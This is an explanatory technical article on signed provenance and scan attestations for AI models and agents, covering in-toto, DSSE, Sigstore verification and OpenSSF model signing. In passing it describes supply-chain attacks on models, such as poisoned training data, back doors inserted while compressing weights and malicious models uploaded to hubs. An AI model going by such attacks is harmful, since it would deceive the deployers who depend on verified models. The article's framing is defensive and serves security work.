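# Signed provenance and security-scan attestations for AI models and agent software

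## What signed statements about AI software are for

An attestation is a signed statement by a named party that something is true of a particular artifact. An artifact is any file or set of files that someone ships, such as a software package, a container image or the weights of a trained model. The best-known attestations describe provenance, which covers what system produced the artifact, from which inputs and with which settings. A scan attestation makes the narrower claim that a named security scanner examined the artifact at a stated time and reported a stated result. Suppliers of ordinary software have published attestations for some years, in formats that programs can read and check. Since about 2023 they have been extending the practice to AI models, and more recently to agents, which combine a model with tools and a loop that lets it act.

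Suppose a company wants an assistant that reads support tickets and issues refunds. It downloads open model weights from one website and an agent program from another, and finds a published safety evaluation in which the model did well. Before the company turns the assistant on, an engineer asks whether this system is the one the evaluators tested.

The evaluators may well have tested the developer's full-precision weights, while the company has a compressed copy made by a third party. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories of GGUF files, a common format for compressed models, on Hugging Face, the main public site for open models. None of the 198 with a usable file had records complete enough for an outsider to repeat the compression and get the same bytes. The gaps don't prove tampering. For four repositories that disclosed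 their main inputs, Liu and Tsai supplied two missing settings and rebuilt seven of eight files exactly on x86 processors. The weights are also only part of the difference. The evaluators wrote their own prompt and may have given the model no tools, whereas the company's version can make payments.

### From training data to a running agent

To build a model, a developer first collects text or images, removes duplicates, adds labels and sometimes generates more examples with another model. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper by Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), places the earliest danger at this stage, because an attacker can poison the data before or during collection and a human labeller can deliberately mislabel it. Training sets are so large, and change so often, that careful human review after every change may not be feasible.

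Training code then turns the data into weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. The code relies on large shared libraries such as PyTorch, so a flaw or back door in a library can reach every model trained with it. Training is also messier than compiling a program. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe ad hoc steps that no central configuration records, and libraries that let engineers feed new data or code into a run in progress, a convenience that an intruder could also use. When the run ends, the developer saves the weights to disk. Some file formats can carry code that executes as soon as a user loads the model.

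Another team or company often takes over at this point. A Google blog post on signing models (2025) describes three usual stages: one group trains a large general model, a different group fine-tunes it for a task, and the result goes into an application. Between stages the model sits on a model hub, a site or internal store for sharing models. Anyone who gains write access to the hub can alter the model, and the change is hard to see. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) distinguishes artifacts such as scripts and prompt templates, whose behaviour a reader can work out from their contents, from trained artifacts, whose behaviour nobody can infer by inspection. An engineer who opens a doctored script might spot the change, but a doctored weights file contains billions of numbers, just as the original did.

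The next step is conversion, in which someone quantizes the model, storing each weight with fewer bits so that it fits on a smaller machine. This produces a new file with different bytes, so the developer's signature on the original weights does not cover it. For GGUF models, the person who makes this file is usually not the developer.

The hub is an attractive target even for attackers who never touch the original model. Cesarano and Monperrus recall that in February 2024 researchers reported roughly one hundred models on Hugging Face that ran malicious code on any machine that loaded them. Chaudhuri and colleagues mention a demonstration in which researchers edited a copy of a popular model to spread misinformation and uploaded it under a legitimate-looking name. The original model was unchanged, so the attack relied on people downloading the wrong one.

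Once the weights reach a server, the operator's settings matter as much as the files. A routing rule can send requests to a different model while every file on disk stays the same. A customer using the model over a network sees only the replies. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) points out that a provider could switch to a cheaper model and the answers would still read as competent. An outside evaluator also has no ordinary way to confirm that the tested model is the one customers get.

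Turning the model into an agent adds several more parts. An agent runtime, the software around the model, gives it prompts, tools, permissions and memory. Some of the tools come from MCP servers, programs that offer them through the Model Context Protocol. The company may also download agent skills, which are bundles of instructions and sometimes scripts for a particular kind of task. Guardrails, which filter the model's output, can block or rewrite its answers, so the finished system can behave quite differently from the model alone. Many of these parts are plain text, and editing one line can change what the agent does.

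According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), deployments commonly sign only the weights or the packaged program, leaving out templates and configuration files, which people keep editing after signing. The paper's attack uses these unsigned files. Signing the whole release and checking all of it at the time of use stops the attack, but few open model hubs do this.

### Digests, signatures, certificates and logs

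Detecting such changes relies mainly on four ideas from cryptography. A cryptographic hash function takes any sequence of bytes and returns a short output of fixed length, called the digest. With the widely used SHA-256, the digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the digest of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Both digests are 64 characters long, and so is the digest of a 200-gigabyte weights file. Nobody has published a practical way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 digest, so in practice a digest identifies exactly one sequence of bytes. If the evaluators print the digest of the file they tested, the company can compute the digest of its own file and compare. A mismatch shows that the files differ, but not whether the difference is harmless compression or sabotage.

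A digest on a web page may not protect a file, because an attacker who can change the file may also be able to change the page. A digital signature addresses this problem. The developer keeps a secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. The developer computes a signature from the private key and the digest, and anyone can check it with the public key. If a dishonest employee of the hub changes one weight, the digest changes, the old signature no longer matches, and the employee cannot make a new one without the private key.

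A certificate is a signed statement by an authority that a public key belongs to a given person, organisation or service. Web browsers use certificates to tell a bank's site from an imitation. For a model, a certificate might tie the signing key to the address release@lab.example, and the company has to check that this is the address it expected. A forger who registers 1ab.example, with the digit one in place of the letter l, can get a real certificate for that name and sign a fake model with a signature that passes verification.

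Certificate authorities also fail. In 2011 intruders at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, issued themselves certificates for other people's websites. Engineers responded with the transparency log, a public append-only record of certificates or, for software, signing events. A lab that watches such a log for its own name can spot an entry for a model it never released. The log doesn't prevent an unauthorized signing but makes the signing hard to hide, so the lab can warn its users within hours. Sigstore, the free signing service that much open-source software now uses, combines short-lived certificates with a log of this kind.

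### Who does what

The SLSA specification, a set of rules for build security, distinguishes producers, verifiers, consumers and the providers of infrastructure such as build services and registries. AI adds parties who test behaviour. In the refund company's case the cast looks like this:

| Role | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Producer | Makes an artifact and releases it | The lab that trained the model; the volunteer who compressed it; the maintainers of the agent program |
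| Build platform | Runs the steps that turn source or data into an artifact, and may sign provenance for them | A hosted build service; a training cluster |
| Scanner | Searches files for malware, unsafe formats or known flaws | A security firm's tool that examines the weights files |
| Evaluator | Tests how a model or agent behaves | The group that published the safety evaluation |
| Registry | Stores artifacts and hands them out | Hugging Face; a package registry |
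| Verifier | Checks attestations before accepting an artifact | The company's deployment software |

The issuer of an attestation is the party whose identity or key signs it, and most of these parties can be issuers. One party can also have more than one role. For example, a package registry may act as verifier for its users. Two roles can also look like one. Chaudhuri and colleagues separate the trainer of a model, who starts the training job, from its publisher, who uploads the result, because the trainer may have reasons not to trust the publisher or the storage in between.

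### Integrity, origin and quality

People who call a model "signed" or "verified" may be referring to its integrity (the bytes are unchanged), its origin (who or what produced them), or its quality (the model is safe, or at least performs its task well).

A signature check alone shows that the files it covers have not changed since they were signed. It only partly establishes their origin, because it identifies the holder of a key but not how that holder got the files. Nesbitt (2026) notes in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* that some registries sign every package they accept, so a release that a thief uploads with a stolen access token gets the same signature as one from the real project. Similarly, Liu and Tsai observe that someone who inserts a back door while compressing a model can still produce a valid signature for the result.

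Provenance supplies the rest of the origin claim. For an ordinary package, it records the source repository, the exact version of the code and the build workflow. It is only as reliable as the platform that writes it. Google includes this condition in its own account of model signing, where the guarantee holds if the training infrastructure is trustworthy and uncompromised. The condition can fail, as it did early in 2026 when attackers used the build pipeline of LiteLLM, a popular library for calling models, to publish a release that stole credentials.

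Quality is a different kind of claim, and checking a signature cannot establish it. Somebody has to examine the artifact and judge it. That person can then sign the judgement, as Chaudhuri and colleagues suggest for evaluation results. The signature ties the verdict to one digest and one evaluator, so nobody can move it to another model undetected. Kainan and Hershman (2026) explain in *Agentic process evidence* that a valid signature shows that a particular signer produced a particular statement, but not that the statement is true or includes every relevant fact. The refund company would still need to ask whether the evaluators were competent and whether their tests were relevant to refunds.

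### Another meaning of "attestation"

Hardware security engineers also use "attestation" to mean remote attestation, a report signed by the hardware itself on what software a running machine has loaded. A remote attestation covers one machine at one time, whereas an attestation about an artifact covers a file and applies to every copy of it, wherever it is stored. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes a typical use of remote attestation, in which a model's weights stay encrypted until the receiving machine's processors report that it meets the conditions the model's builder set. The refund company could use an attestation from the evaluators to identify the model they tested, and a remote attestation from a rented server to identify the software loaded there.

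### Where the methods came from

The methods for signing statements about artifacts began in ordinary software. *in-toto* (Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues, 2019) reports that developers were securing single steps, for instance by signing code changes or packages, but not the links between steps. It cites the case of Linux Mint, a free operating system, where intruders broke into the web server and redirected downloads to a modified disk image. Every package in the image was signed. The image's checksum did not match, but the image went unchecked, and within a couple of hours the attackers had a network of a hundred hijacked machines. With in-toto, a project's owner signs a plan of the steps and who may perform them, and each performer signs a record of what went into the step and what came out.

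Two years later, after attackers had planted code in the build system of the software company SolarWinds, Google published SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which drew on an internal system Google had used for more than eight years. Google's *Introducing SLSA, an End-to-End Framework for Supply Chain Integrity* (2021) lists eight points of attack between the programmer and the user, with a known example for each. It states that SLSA does not directly address one of them, the malicious package with a name close to a real one. The Open Source Security Foundation, the industry body that had taken over SLSA, released version 1.0 in April 2023 (Google, 2023).

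That October, Google (2023) argued that training is a kind of build and training data a kind of dependency, so Sigstore and SLSA could also be used for models, given more work on how to describe datasets and pretrained models. In April 2025, Google, NVIDIA and the security firm HiddenLayer released a stable library for signing models. By October 2026, Kainan and Hershman of the software company JFrog were proposing to use in-toto statements, inside the signed wrapper DSSE, to record which agent sessions had contributed to a code change.

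## How an attestation is built, signed and checked

JFrog's proposal has the same layers as many other attestations. The innermost is the in-toto Statement, a short piece of JSON (a text format for structured data) that identifies an artifact and contains a claim about it. The Statement and a signature go into an envelope in the DSSE (Dead Simple Signing Envelope) format. Sigstore's tools then wrap the envelope in a bundle with the evidence anyone needs to find out who signed and when.

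### The Statement

Suppose the lab at lab.example releases a small model for handling refunds, in a file named refund.gguf. To keep the arithmetic easy to repeat, let the file contain only the word "hello". The lab could write this Statement:

```
{
  "_type": "https://in-toto.io/Statement/v1",
  "subject": [
    {
      "name": "refund.gguf",
      "digest": {
        "sha256": "2cf24dba5fb0a30e26e83b2ac5b9e29e1b161e5c1fa7425e73043362938b9824"
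      }
    }
  ],
  "predicateType": "https://lab.example/release/v1",
  "predicate": { "version": "1.0" }
}
```

The `_type` field gives the version of the Statement format, so a program can parse the rest correctly. The `subject` field lists the artifacts the claim is about. This example lists one, but a Statement can list many.

Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, each subject has a digest and may have a name. The producer and consumer agree on what the name means, but only the digest determines whether the Statement applies to a file. The Statement still applies if the refund company renames its copy to model.gguf, but it doesn't apply to a different model saved as refund.gguf.

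A subject can carry digests from several hash functions, and one match is enough. This is a risk when one of the functions is MD5, because an attacker can construct two files, one harmless and one malicious, with the same MD5 digest. If a Statement lists both SHA-256 and MD5 digests and a verifier accepts either, the attacker could get the harmless file attested and ship the malicious one. The specification leaves the choice of acceptable functions to the producer and the verifier, so a careful verifier ignores the MD5 digest.

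`predicateType` identifies the kind of claim, and `predicate` holds its details. The type looks like a web address so that the owner of a domain can create names without colliding with anyone else's. Here the lab has defined its own type, and `predicate` contains only a version number. Most issuers would do better to use an existing type, such as one for provenance or scan results, because other people's tools can already read it. The in-toto maintainers publish a set of types they have vetted.

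The predicate can also be empty if its type alone conveys the claim. For example, when version 3 of Cosign, Sigstore's command-line tool, signs a container image, the "signature" is a Statement with an empty predicate, according to *OCI Storage Encoding Format* in the manual for Tekton, a build system.

Nothing so far shows who wrote the Statement. Anybody could have typed it.

### The envelope

A DSSE envelope has three fields. `payload` holds the Statement's bytes in base64, which represents bytes as text. `payloadType` identifies the type of message in the payload, which is `application/vnd.in-toto+json` for in-toto Statements in JSON. `signatures` holds one or more signatures.

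A signature may come with a `keyid`, a hint about which public key to try. The signature does not cover the hint, and Sigstore's *package dsse*, which defines the envelope's fields, marks it as unauthenticated. A program can therefore use the hint to choose among keys it already trusts, but must not use it as a reason to trust a new key.

The obvious thing to sign would be the payload. DSSE signs a slightly longer string, the pre-authentication encoding, which consists of the following parts with a single space between them:

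- the text "DSSEv1"
- the length of the type
- the type
- the length of the body
- the body

"Body" here means the payload before base64, and the lengths are in bytes. The in-toto type is 28 characters long. With the 11-byte body `{"ok":true}`, the signer therefore signs:

```
DSSEv1 28 application/vnd.in-toto+json 11 {"ok":true}
```

The lab's Statement is 244 bytes long when written on one line without spaces, so its encoding has 244 where this one has 11. To check the signature, a program rebuilds the string from the envelope and tests the signature against it.

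DSSE signs the type along with the body to stop people from passing off one kind of message as another. Suppose the lab uses the same key in two internal systems. The testing system signs `{"ok":true}` to record that a test run finished, while the publishing system treats `{"ok":true}` as permission to release a model. If the signature covered only the body, an intruder could copy a signed test record into the publishing system and release any model. With DSSE, changing the message's type changes the signed string, so the signature fails. This protection works only if the two systems use different types, which is why DSSE recommends a specific type over a general one such as `application/json`.

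The lengths also prevent one signature from fitting two different pairs of type and body. If a signer joined the two parts without lengths, type "ab" with body "c" and type "a" with body "bc" would both give "abc". With lengths, the strings are "2 ab 1 c" and "1 a 2 bc".

This protection doesn't distinguish a provenance record from a scan result, because both are in-toto Statements and have the same `payloadType`. A program has to read `predicateType` inside the signed body to tell them apart.

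### Signing bytes or signing data

DSSE also avoids a problem with JSON, which allows many ways to write the same data. `{"ok":true}` and `{"ok": true}` mean the same to any JSON parser, but the extra space in the second gives it a different digest. If a program along the way reads the message and writes it out again with the space, a signature over the original bytes no longer matches.

One solution is canonicalisation, in which the signer and the verifier each rewrite the data in a single agreed form, with fixed rules for spacing, field order and number notation. The signature covers that form. IETF's *JWS/CT* (2022), a draft for signing JSON in this way, favours the method because the signed message remains ordinary JSON, which engineers can read in a log and debug. A DSSE payload is a block of base64, a third longer than the original and unreadable until decoded.

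Canonicalisation only works if every program produces exactly the same form of the same data. Nora Foundation's *Canonicalization (RFC 8785 JCS)*, a lesson on the most common set of rules, lists four recurring bugs. For example, programs disagree about how to sort unusual characters or how to write very large numbers. Usually the only harm is that a valid signature is rejected.

A worse problem arises when the code that checks the signature and the code that uses the data read the same message differently. Given `{"ok":false,"ok":true}`, some parsers keep the first value and others keep the last, so an attacker can look for a message that seems harmless to the checker but means something else to the application. XML, an older data format, had a long history of this problem. A contributor to a W3C mailing list pointed out in 2021 that XML signatures had led to vulnerabilities even where the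 signature library was correct, because the application's code handled the data less carefully.

DSSE treats the body as opaque bytes. The verifier decodes the base64 and checks the signature over exactly those bytes before parsing them, so it knows who signed a Statement before running a JSON parser on content that may come from an attacker. When maintainers of in-toto and TUF, a framework for secure software updates, discussed a new signature format, developers of a PHP client asked for this order, preferably with no JSON parsing at all before the signature check. The program must pass on the same bytes that it checked. If it extracts the payload from the envelope a second time, the two results can differ, and it may pass on bytes whose signature it never checked.

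DSSE makes the better trade-off for attestations. Strangers will check them with software written in many programming languages, and canonicalisation tends to go wrong across languages. DSSE's encoded payload can be made readable again with a single command.

### The bundle

The refund company now has a Statement and a signature. It still needs the signer's public key and some reason to think that the key belongs to the lab. The Sigstore bundle supplies this evidence in the same file, which by convention would be named refund.gguf.sigstore.json. In version 0.3 of the format, with the long values cut short, the lab's bundle looks like this:

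```
{
  "mediaType": "application/vnd.dev.sigstore.bundle.v0.3+json",
  "verificationMaterial": {
    "certificate": { "rawBytes": "MIIC..." },
    "tlogEntries": [ { "canonicalizedBody": "eyJh...", ... } ],
    "timestampVerificationData": {
      "rfc3161Timestamps": [ { "signedTimestamp": "MIIE..." } ]
    }
  },
  "dsseEnvelope": {
    "payload": "eyJfdHlwZSI6Imh0dHBz...",
    "payloadType": "application/vnd.in-toto+json",
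    "signatures": [ { "sig": "MEUC..." } ]
  }
}
```

The envelope is at the bottom, with the Statement in `payload`. Above it, `certificate` connects the public key to the signer's account. `tlogEntries` holds the record from the public transparency log, and `timestampVerificationData` holds signed timestamps. `mediaType` gives the version of the bundle format.

DSSE allows several signatures in one envelope, but Sigstore's *package v1*, the schema for bundles, requires exactly one, and a program must reject a bundle with any other number. A bundle has room for only one signer's evidence, and a single signature keeps the rules for checking simple. An outside evaluator that also wanted to vouch for the model would publish a second bundle.

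The bundle also leaves out the root certificate, on which trust in all the others depends. The verifier must already have it from another source. Otherwise a forger could include his own root certificate, and everything beneath it would pass verification.

### Signing without a long-lived key

In older schemes a developer creates one private key and guards it for years. People lose such keys, and thieves can use a stolen one for as long as nobody notices. Sigstore's usual method is to make a new key for every signature and throw it away afterwards. Its users call this "keyless" signing, although there is a key for a few minutes. It goes as follows:

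1. The signer logs in to an identity provider such as Google or GitHub and receives an identity token, a short signed message that names the account and the provider. A build service can get a token without any human present. Sigstore's *OIDC Usage in Fulcio* gives a few lines of configuration that do this for a job on GitLab. The token also names the service it is meant for, so a service that checks this field will refuse a token issued for somewhere else.

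2. The signer's software makes a fresh pair of keys in memory. It sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. It also signs the account name with the new private key, to prove that it holds that key. Without such proof, a person could get a certificate that joined his own account to somebody else's public key.

3. Fulcio checks the token against the identity provider's published keys and prepares a certificate, which is valid for ten minutes according to Sigstore's *Fulcio*. Before handing it over, Fulcio submits a preliminary version to a public log of certificates. The log returns a signed receipt, and Fulcio puts the receipt inside the final certificate.

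4. The software signs the encoded Statement. It sends a hash of the signature to a timestamping service, which returns a signed record of the time.

5. The software sends the signature, the certificate and the signed content or its digest to Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log for signatures. Rekor checks that the signature is valid, adds an entry and returns evidence of it.

6. The software discards the private key.

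Sigstore's *Certificate Issuing Overview* explains that the certificate log is separate from Rekor and contains only certificates, while Rekor records signatures and attestations. A lab can therefore use the certificate log to see when anyone gets a certificate in its name, and Rekor to see what they signed with it.

The certificate lasts only ten minutes, but people download models for years. The verifier therefore uses the signed timestamp to check that the certificate was valid when the signature was made, so the signature can still be verified after the certificate expires. Someone who recovered the lab's discarded key a week later could still make signatures with it, but an honest timestamping service would date them after the certificate expired, and the verifier would reject them.

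These times originally came from Rekor's own clock. Sigstore's *Spec* for client software notes that outsiders cannot verify that clock and recommends a separate timestamping service. The second version of Rekor, which Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* announced in October 2025, no longer returns signed timestamps. It doesn't store attestations either, so publishers need to keep them beside the artifact.

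Sigstore had planned to move everyone to the new version of the log but later decided to keep the first version as the default on its public service for the foreseeable future. Both the new version and the coming switch to quantum-resistant signatures require changes in client software, and Sigstore preferred not to disrupt users twice. Projects can opt in to the new log now, and AICR, a project described in NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing*, uses it by default.

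Sigstore has also become more flexible about signature algorithms. Most of it previously used a single algorithm, an elliptic-curve scheme with SHA-256. *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026), from the security firm Trail of Bits, calls this deliberate. A fixed algorithm prevents an attacker from steering the two sides towards a weaker one, but it is also hard to replace. The firm's engineers have since made the algorithm configurable, within a list that each Fulcio or Rekor operator sets, and have written trial versions of two post-quantum schemes.

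Signers give up some privacy, because an email address in a certificate goes into a public log that nobody can edit. Sigstore lets signers skip Rekor for privacy if a timestamping service dates the signature, but verifiers who require a log entry will reject a signature without one.

### What the certificate binds

A Fulcio certificate connects a public key to an account or an automated workflow. According to Sigstore's *Threat Model*, if the identity provider and Sigstore are working properly, a valid signature from release@lab.example shows only that somebody logged in to that account and signed at a particular time. That person may have stolen the password, or may be an employee who meant to sign last week's file instead. Neither the certificate nor the signature can reveal such problems.

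When signing is automated, the certificate may not name a person. Debian's *verification.md* includes the result of checking a package from Sigstore's own JavaScript project. The certificate lists the workflow file release.yml on the main branch of the project's repository, and GitHub as the identity provider. It also records that a push of new code triggered the run, and the version of the code involved. This is more informative than an email address, because a reader can look up what the workflow does.

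It also means that anyone who can start the workflow can obtain the signature. PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, tells its users that attestations are no substitute for limiting who can trigger a publishing workflow.

### Checking an attestation in order

Before checking anything, the refund company's deployment software needs Sigstore's public keys from a source that an attacker can't replace. Sigstore distributes them under a root of trust with five keyholders from different companies and universities. As Sigstore describes it, adding a new top-level key requires three of the five keyholders. Anyone who could substitute false root keys could impersonate Fulcio and Rekor, and every later check would pass.

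The first six steps below follow the order in Sigstore's client specification. The last two check the envelope's contents. If any step fails, the software should reject the attestation.

| Step | Check | What an attacker gains if the software skips it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Time | The signed timestamp is genuine and belongs to this signature | A thief with an old key can sign today and claim that the certificate was still valid |
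| 2. Certificate | It leads back to Fulcio's root and was valid at that time | A forger can write his own certificate for release@lab.example |
| 3. Certificate log | The certificate contains a valid receipt from the log | An intruder inside Fulcio can issue certificates that the lab never sees |
| 4. Identity | The certificate names the expected account or workflow, at the expected identity provider | Anyone with an account Sigstore accepts can sign a malicious model |
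| 5. Rekor entry | The entry contains this signature, this certificate and this artifact's digest | A thief using the lab's account can point to an unrelated entry and keep the signing out of the log |
| 6. Signature | It matches the encoded type and body, under the key in the certificate | Anyone can attach a genuine certificate to an invented Statement |
| 7. Types | `payloadType`, `_type` and `predicateType` are the ones the software wants | A signed report that a scan found malware can pass as a release approval |
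| 8. Subject | The digest of the downloaded file matches one in the Statement | A genuine attestation for a good model can accompany a bad one |

The software establishes the signing time first because it needs to check that the certificate, which lasts only ten minutes, was valid when the signature was made. The subject check is the only step that connects this evidence to the file on the company's disk, and it requires the software to compute the file's digest itself.

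Even Sigstore's own tools have had bugs in these steps. In January 2026, Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-22703* (2026) described a flaw at step 5 in Cosign before versions 2.6.2 and 3.0.4. Cosign would accept a bundle built with a real Rekor entry that belonged to something else.

According to Docker's *CVE-2026-22703*, the attacker must already have stolen an identity or a signing key, which helps explain the medium severity score of 5.5 out of 10. The Rekor log is meant to expose such theft, but an owner watching it would have seen no sign of it. The certificate log would still have shown the theft if the thief had used a Fulcio certificate, but not if the thief had used a stolen long-lived key.

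A second Cosign flaw let a public key inside an old-format bundle bypass verification, and NewReleases' *github sigstore/cosign v2.6.5* records the August 2026 fix. An outdated checking program can therefore expose a verifier even if its rules are good. Cosign's 3.1 releases sign in the newer bundle format by default but still accept the old one. According to Sigstore's *Cosign v3 is now available*, Cosign had fallen behind Sigstore's other client software in adopting newer features.

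### Knowing whose signature to expect

The identity check deserves the most attention because it can fail without a break-in. Moore (2021), in *Santa's signatures part 1*, compares an unchecked signature to a Christmas card signed "Santa Claus". Anyone could have written the name, so a child needs more evidence that the card came from Santa.

The forger can get a valid Sigstore signature for a malicious model. Suppose he logs in with his own account, mallory@mail.example, and signs a malicious refund.gguf. Fulcio gives him a genuine certificate, the timestamp is correct, Rekor logs the signature properly, and the digest matches his file. Every step in the table passes except the fourth. If the refund company's tool accepts any valid Sigstore signature, it will install his model.

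The verifier has to specify both the account and the identity provider, which Sigstore's commands call the "issuer" (unrelated to the issuer of an attestation). More than one provider may be able to issue a token for the same email address, so a verifier who checks only the address is relying on the least careful of those providers.

The company also needs to know the right identity before it checks anything. Sigstore's *The Importance of Verification* advises projects to publish it somewhere easy to find that only trusted people can change. The Python Software Foundation keeps a table of its signed releases with each release manager's email address and identity provider. Like a digest, the identity gives little protection if it appears only on the download page, where an attacker could replace it along with the model. A company that saved the identity from an earlier release would notice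 the change.

For automated signing, people often check the signer's identity against a pattern instead of an exact name. A Sigstore tutorial checks a Java library by requiring GitHub's build service as the identity provider and accepting any identity within the repository leplusorg/ristretto. This would reject the forger's email account, but it accepts every workflow on every branch of that repository. A contributor who is allowed to push an experimental branch could therefore add a workflow there whose signatures pass the check. Naming the release workflow and the main branch in the check prevents this.

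A carelessly written pattern can be worse. For example, one that ends with "leplusorg" instead of "leplusorg/" would also accept a newly registered account named leplusorg-releases.

### When an account or a service is compromised

Checking the signer's identity doesn't stop an attacker who controls the trusted account. The attacker can sign anything that account is trusted to sign, and all eight steps will pass. An attacker who controls the identity provider can do the same with every account at that provider. Sigstore recommends that signers use two-factor authentication, but the login protocol doesn't let Sigstore check whether they do.

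A break-in at Fulcio would be at least as serious, since the intruder could issue certificates in anybody's name. To get past step 3, though, he would need to put them in the certificate log, where the real owners could find them. An attacker who controlled Rekor could do less, because he could not sign as the lab. He could deny that an entry exists, or falsify the log's times so that a signature made after its certificate expired seemed valid. A verifier who requires a time from a separate timestamping service is protected against the falsified times.

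All of this depends on somebody reading the logs. According to Sigstore's *Security model*, users must do this themselves, because Fulcio does not watch for unauthorized certificates on their behalf. Sigstore offers a free monitoring program that searches for a given identity, but according to Sigstore's threat model, the search covers only Rekor's entry type for ordinary signatures. Attestations have had their own entry type, so a lab that relies on this search could miss a forged attestation. Rekor's second version, however, can log a DSSE envelope under the ordinary type.

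The certificate log covers both cases, because each keyless signature normally uses a new certificate. If a lab signed ten attestations this year but finds eleven certificates in its name, one is unaccounted for.

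## What it means to sign a model

A lab can sign refund.gguf like any other single file, but many models are directories. The weights may fill dozens of files of several gigabytes each. The directory also holds a configuration file that describes the network, a tokenizer that turns text into the numbers the model takes as input, and often a chat template, a text pattern that marks where each speaker's message begins and ends. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a format from the Open Source Security Foundation, lets a signer cover the whole directory at once.

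Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains why two simpler methods work badly. If the lab signs a single archive of all the files, a user who needs only one file has to download and check the whole archive. If the lab signs each file separately, someone can combine the weights from one release with the tokenizer from another, and every signature will be valid even though the lab never released that combination.

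OMS uses a manifest, a list of every file's path and digest. The signer hashes each file, writes the manifest and signs it once. For a larger version of the refund model, the manifest might contain these entries (with invented digests):

```
config.json              51c0a7...
tokenizer.json           e83b12...
chat_template.jinja      9e27f4...
weights-1.safetensors    07d5c9...
weights-2.safetensors    b46e30...
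```

The signer puts the manifest in an in-toto Statement, wraps the Statement in a DSSE envelope, and stores the envelope in a Sigstore bundle, as with other attestations. The signer saves the bundle as a separate file and leaves the model's files unchanged, so the method works with any model format.

### Checking the files

According to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation for the main OMS library, the library verifies a model by checking the signature, then hashing the files on disk and comparing the results with the signed manifest. An altered file has the wrong digest, a missing file leaves a manifest entry unmatched, and an added file has no entry. A renamed file counts as one missing file and one added file, even though its bytes are the same. Programs find files by name, so someone who swapped the names of config.json and an old backup would change the settings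 a program loads without editing either file.

Red Hat's engineers demonstrated the check on one of IBM's Granite models. They signed the model and verified it successfully. When they deleted config.json and verified the model again, the check failed.

Verification should be just as strict about added files, because an attacker who can't alter the signed files might add a script that the loading program runs. Version 1.1.0 of the library introduced an option to ignore unsigned files, which is safe only if the company's software never loads them.

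The library skips Git's bookkeeping files by default, and signers can exclude others, such as a README. Since version 1.1.0 the signature has recorded these exclusions, and the verifying program can apply them automatically. If the lab excluded the chat template, anyone could edit it and verification would still succeed, so a careful verifier reads the list of exclusions.

According to Sigstore's *Releases*, the command-line tool in the first stable version could report that verification had passed, and exit with a success code, after the signature check had failed. A deployment script that relied on that exit code would have accepted a tampered model. Version 1.0.1 fixed the bug.

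### Keys, certificates or Sigstore

A signer can use a plain key pair, a certificate from a company's own authority, or Sigstore's keyless method, all with the same manifest and bundle format. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends the keyless method as the default, partly because its public log would expose an insider who signed an unauthorized model in the company's name. A lab that uses a plain key has no such log to search if a thief copies the key. However, keys and certificates work without an internet connection, and signers can keep the key in a hardware device.

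The verifier has to choose the method and specify the expected key, certificate or identity, because the library has no default for these. Where the verifier gets them also matters. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells customers to download the company's certificate from NGC, the same catalogue that supplies the models and signatures, so someone who controlled NGC could replace all three.

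### Who signs and who checks

*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny et al., 2025) announced the first stable library on 4 April 2025. That June, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens et al., 2025) gave the format its present name. Version 1.1.1 of the library followed in October and was still the latest in May 2026.

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in NGC since March 2025, shortly before the stable release. The catalogue includes a version of Meta's Llama 3.1, on which a valid NVIDIA signature identifies the publisher, not the company that trained the model. IBM signs its Granite models but calls the feature experimental. Google was prototyping model signing in 2025, according to HiddenLayer.

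NVIDIA signs its models just before publication. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing as early as possible, because an insider could alter a model between the end of training and its release. In 2024, an intern at ByteDance sabotaged the company's internal models. CoSAI also sees value in another signature at publication, which would show that the model went through the normal release process.

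Checking signatures lags behind signing models. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) found that operators still have to set up verification by hand when they load a model onto a server. Red Hat ships a Sigstore add-on that verifies the model before a program starts, but only for programs that the operator has labelled. Kliukovkin has proposed that KServe, a widely used model-serving platform, verify models when it downloads their weights. The proposal was still under review in July 2026.

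Kliukovkin's design also addresses rollback, in which an attacker who controls the storage supplies an old model with a known flaw. The old signature is genuine, so a verifier that checked only the signer's identity would accept the old model. His design would have the verifier also require the expected model name and, where possible, the expected version.

### Hashing very large weights

Signing and verification both involve reading the whole model, and Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing* describes hashing as the slowest part. SHA-256 processes a file in order, with each step depending on the one before. The library can therefore divide large files into one-gigabyte pieces and hash several at once, which makes the manifest longer. It also supports BLAKE3, which can hash many parts of a file in parallel.

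Hashing a model while it downloads adds almost no time. Kliukovkin tested this with 140 gigabytes of data, about the size of a 70-billion-parameter model. The download took about 37 minutes with or without SHA-256 hashing. Hashing afterwards raised the total to about 57 minutes, because the machine had to read all the data back from disk. He did not time the signature check, which takes the same time whatever the model's size.

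Verifying a model every time it loads is harder, especially when the weights go straight from storage to a graphics processor (GPU) without passing through the main processor. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) moves the hashing onto the GPU. It divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, and thousands of GPU threads hash the blocks at the same time. It then hashes the resulting digests in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one digest remains, forming a Merkle tree. GPT2-XL, the largest model tested, has about a million blocks and needs about twenty rounds of pairing.

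Sentry can also use lattice hashing, which adds the digests together instead of pairing them. For two sets of data S and T with nothing in common, the digest H satisfies

H(S and T together) = H(S) + H(T)

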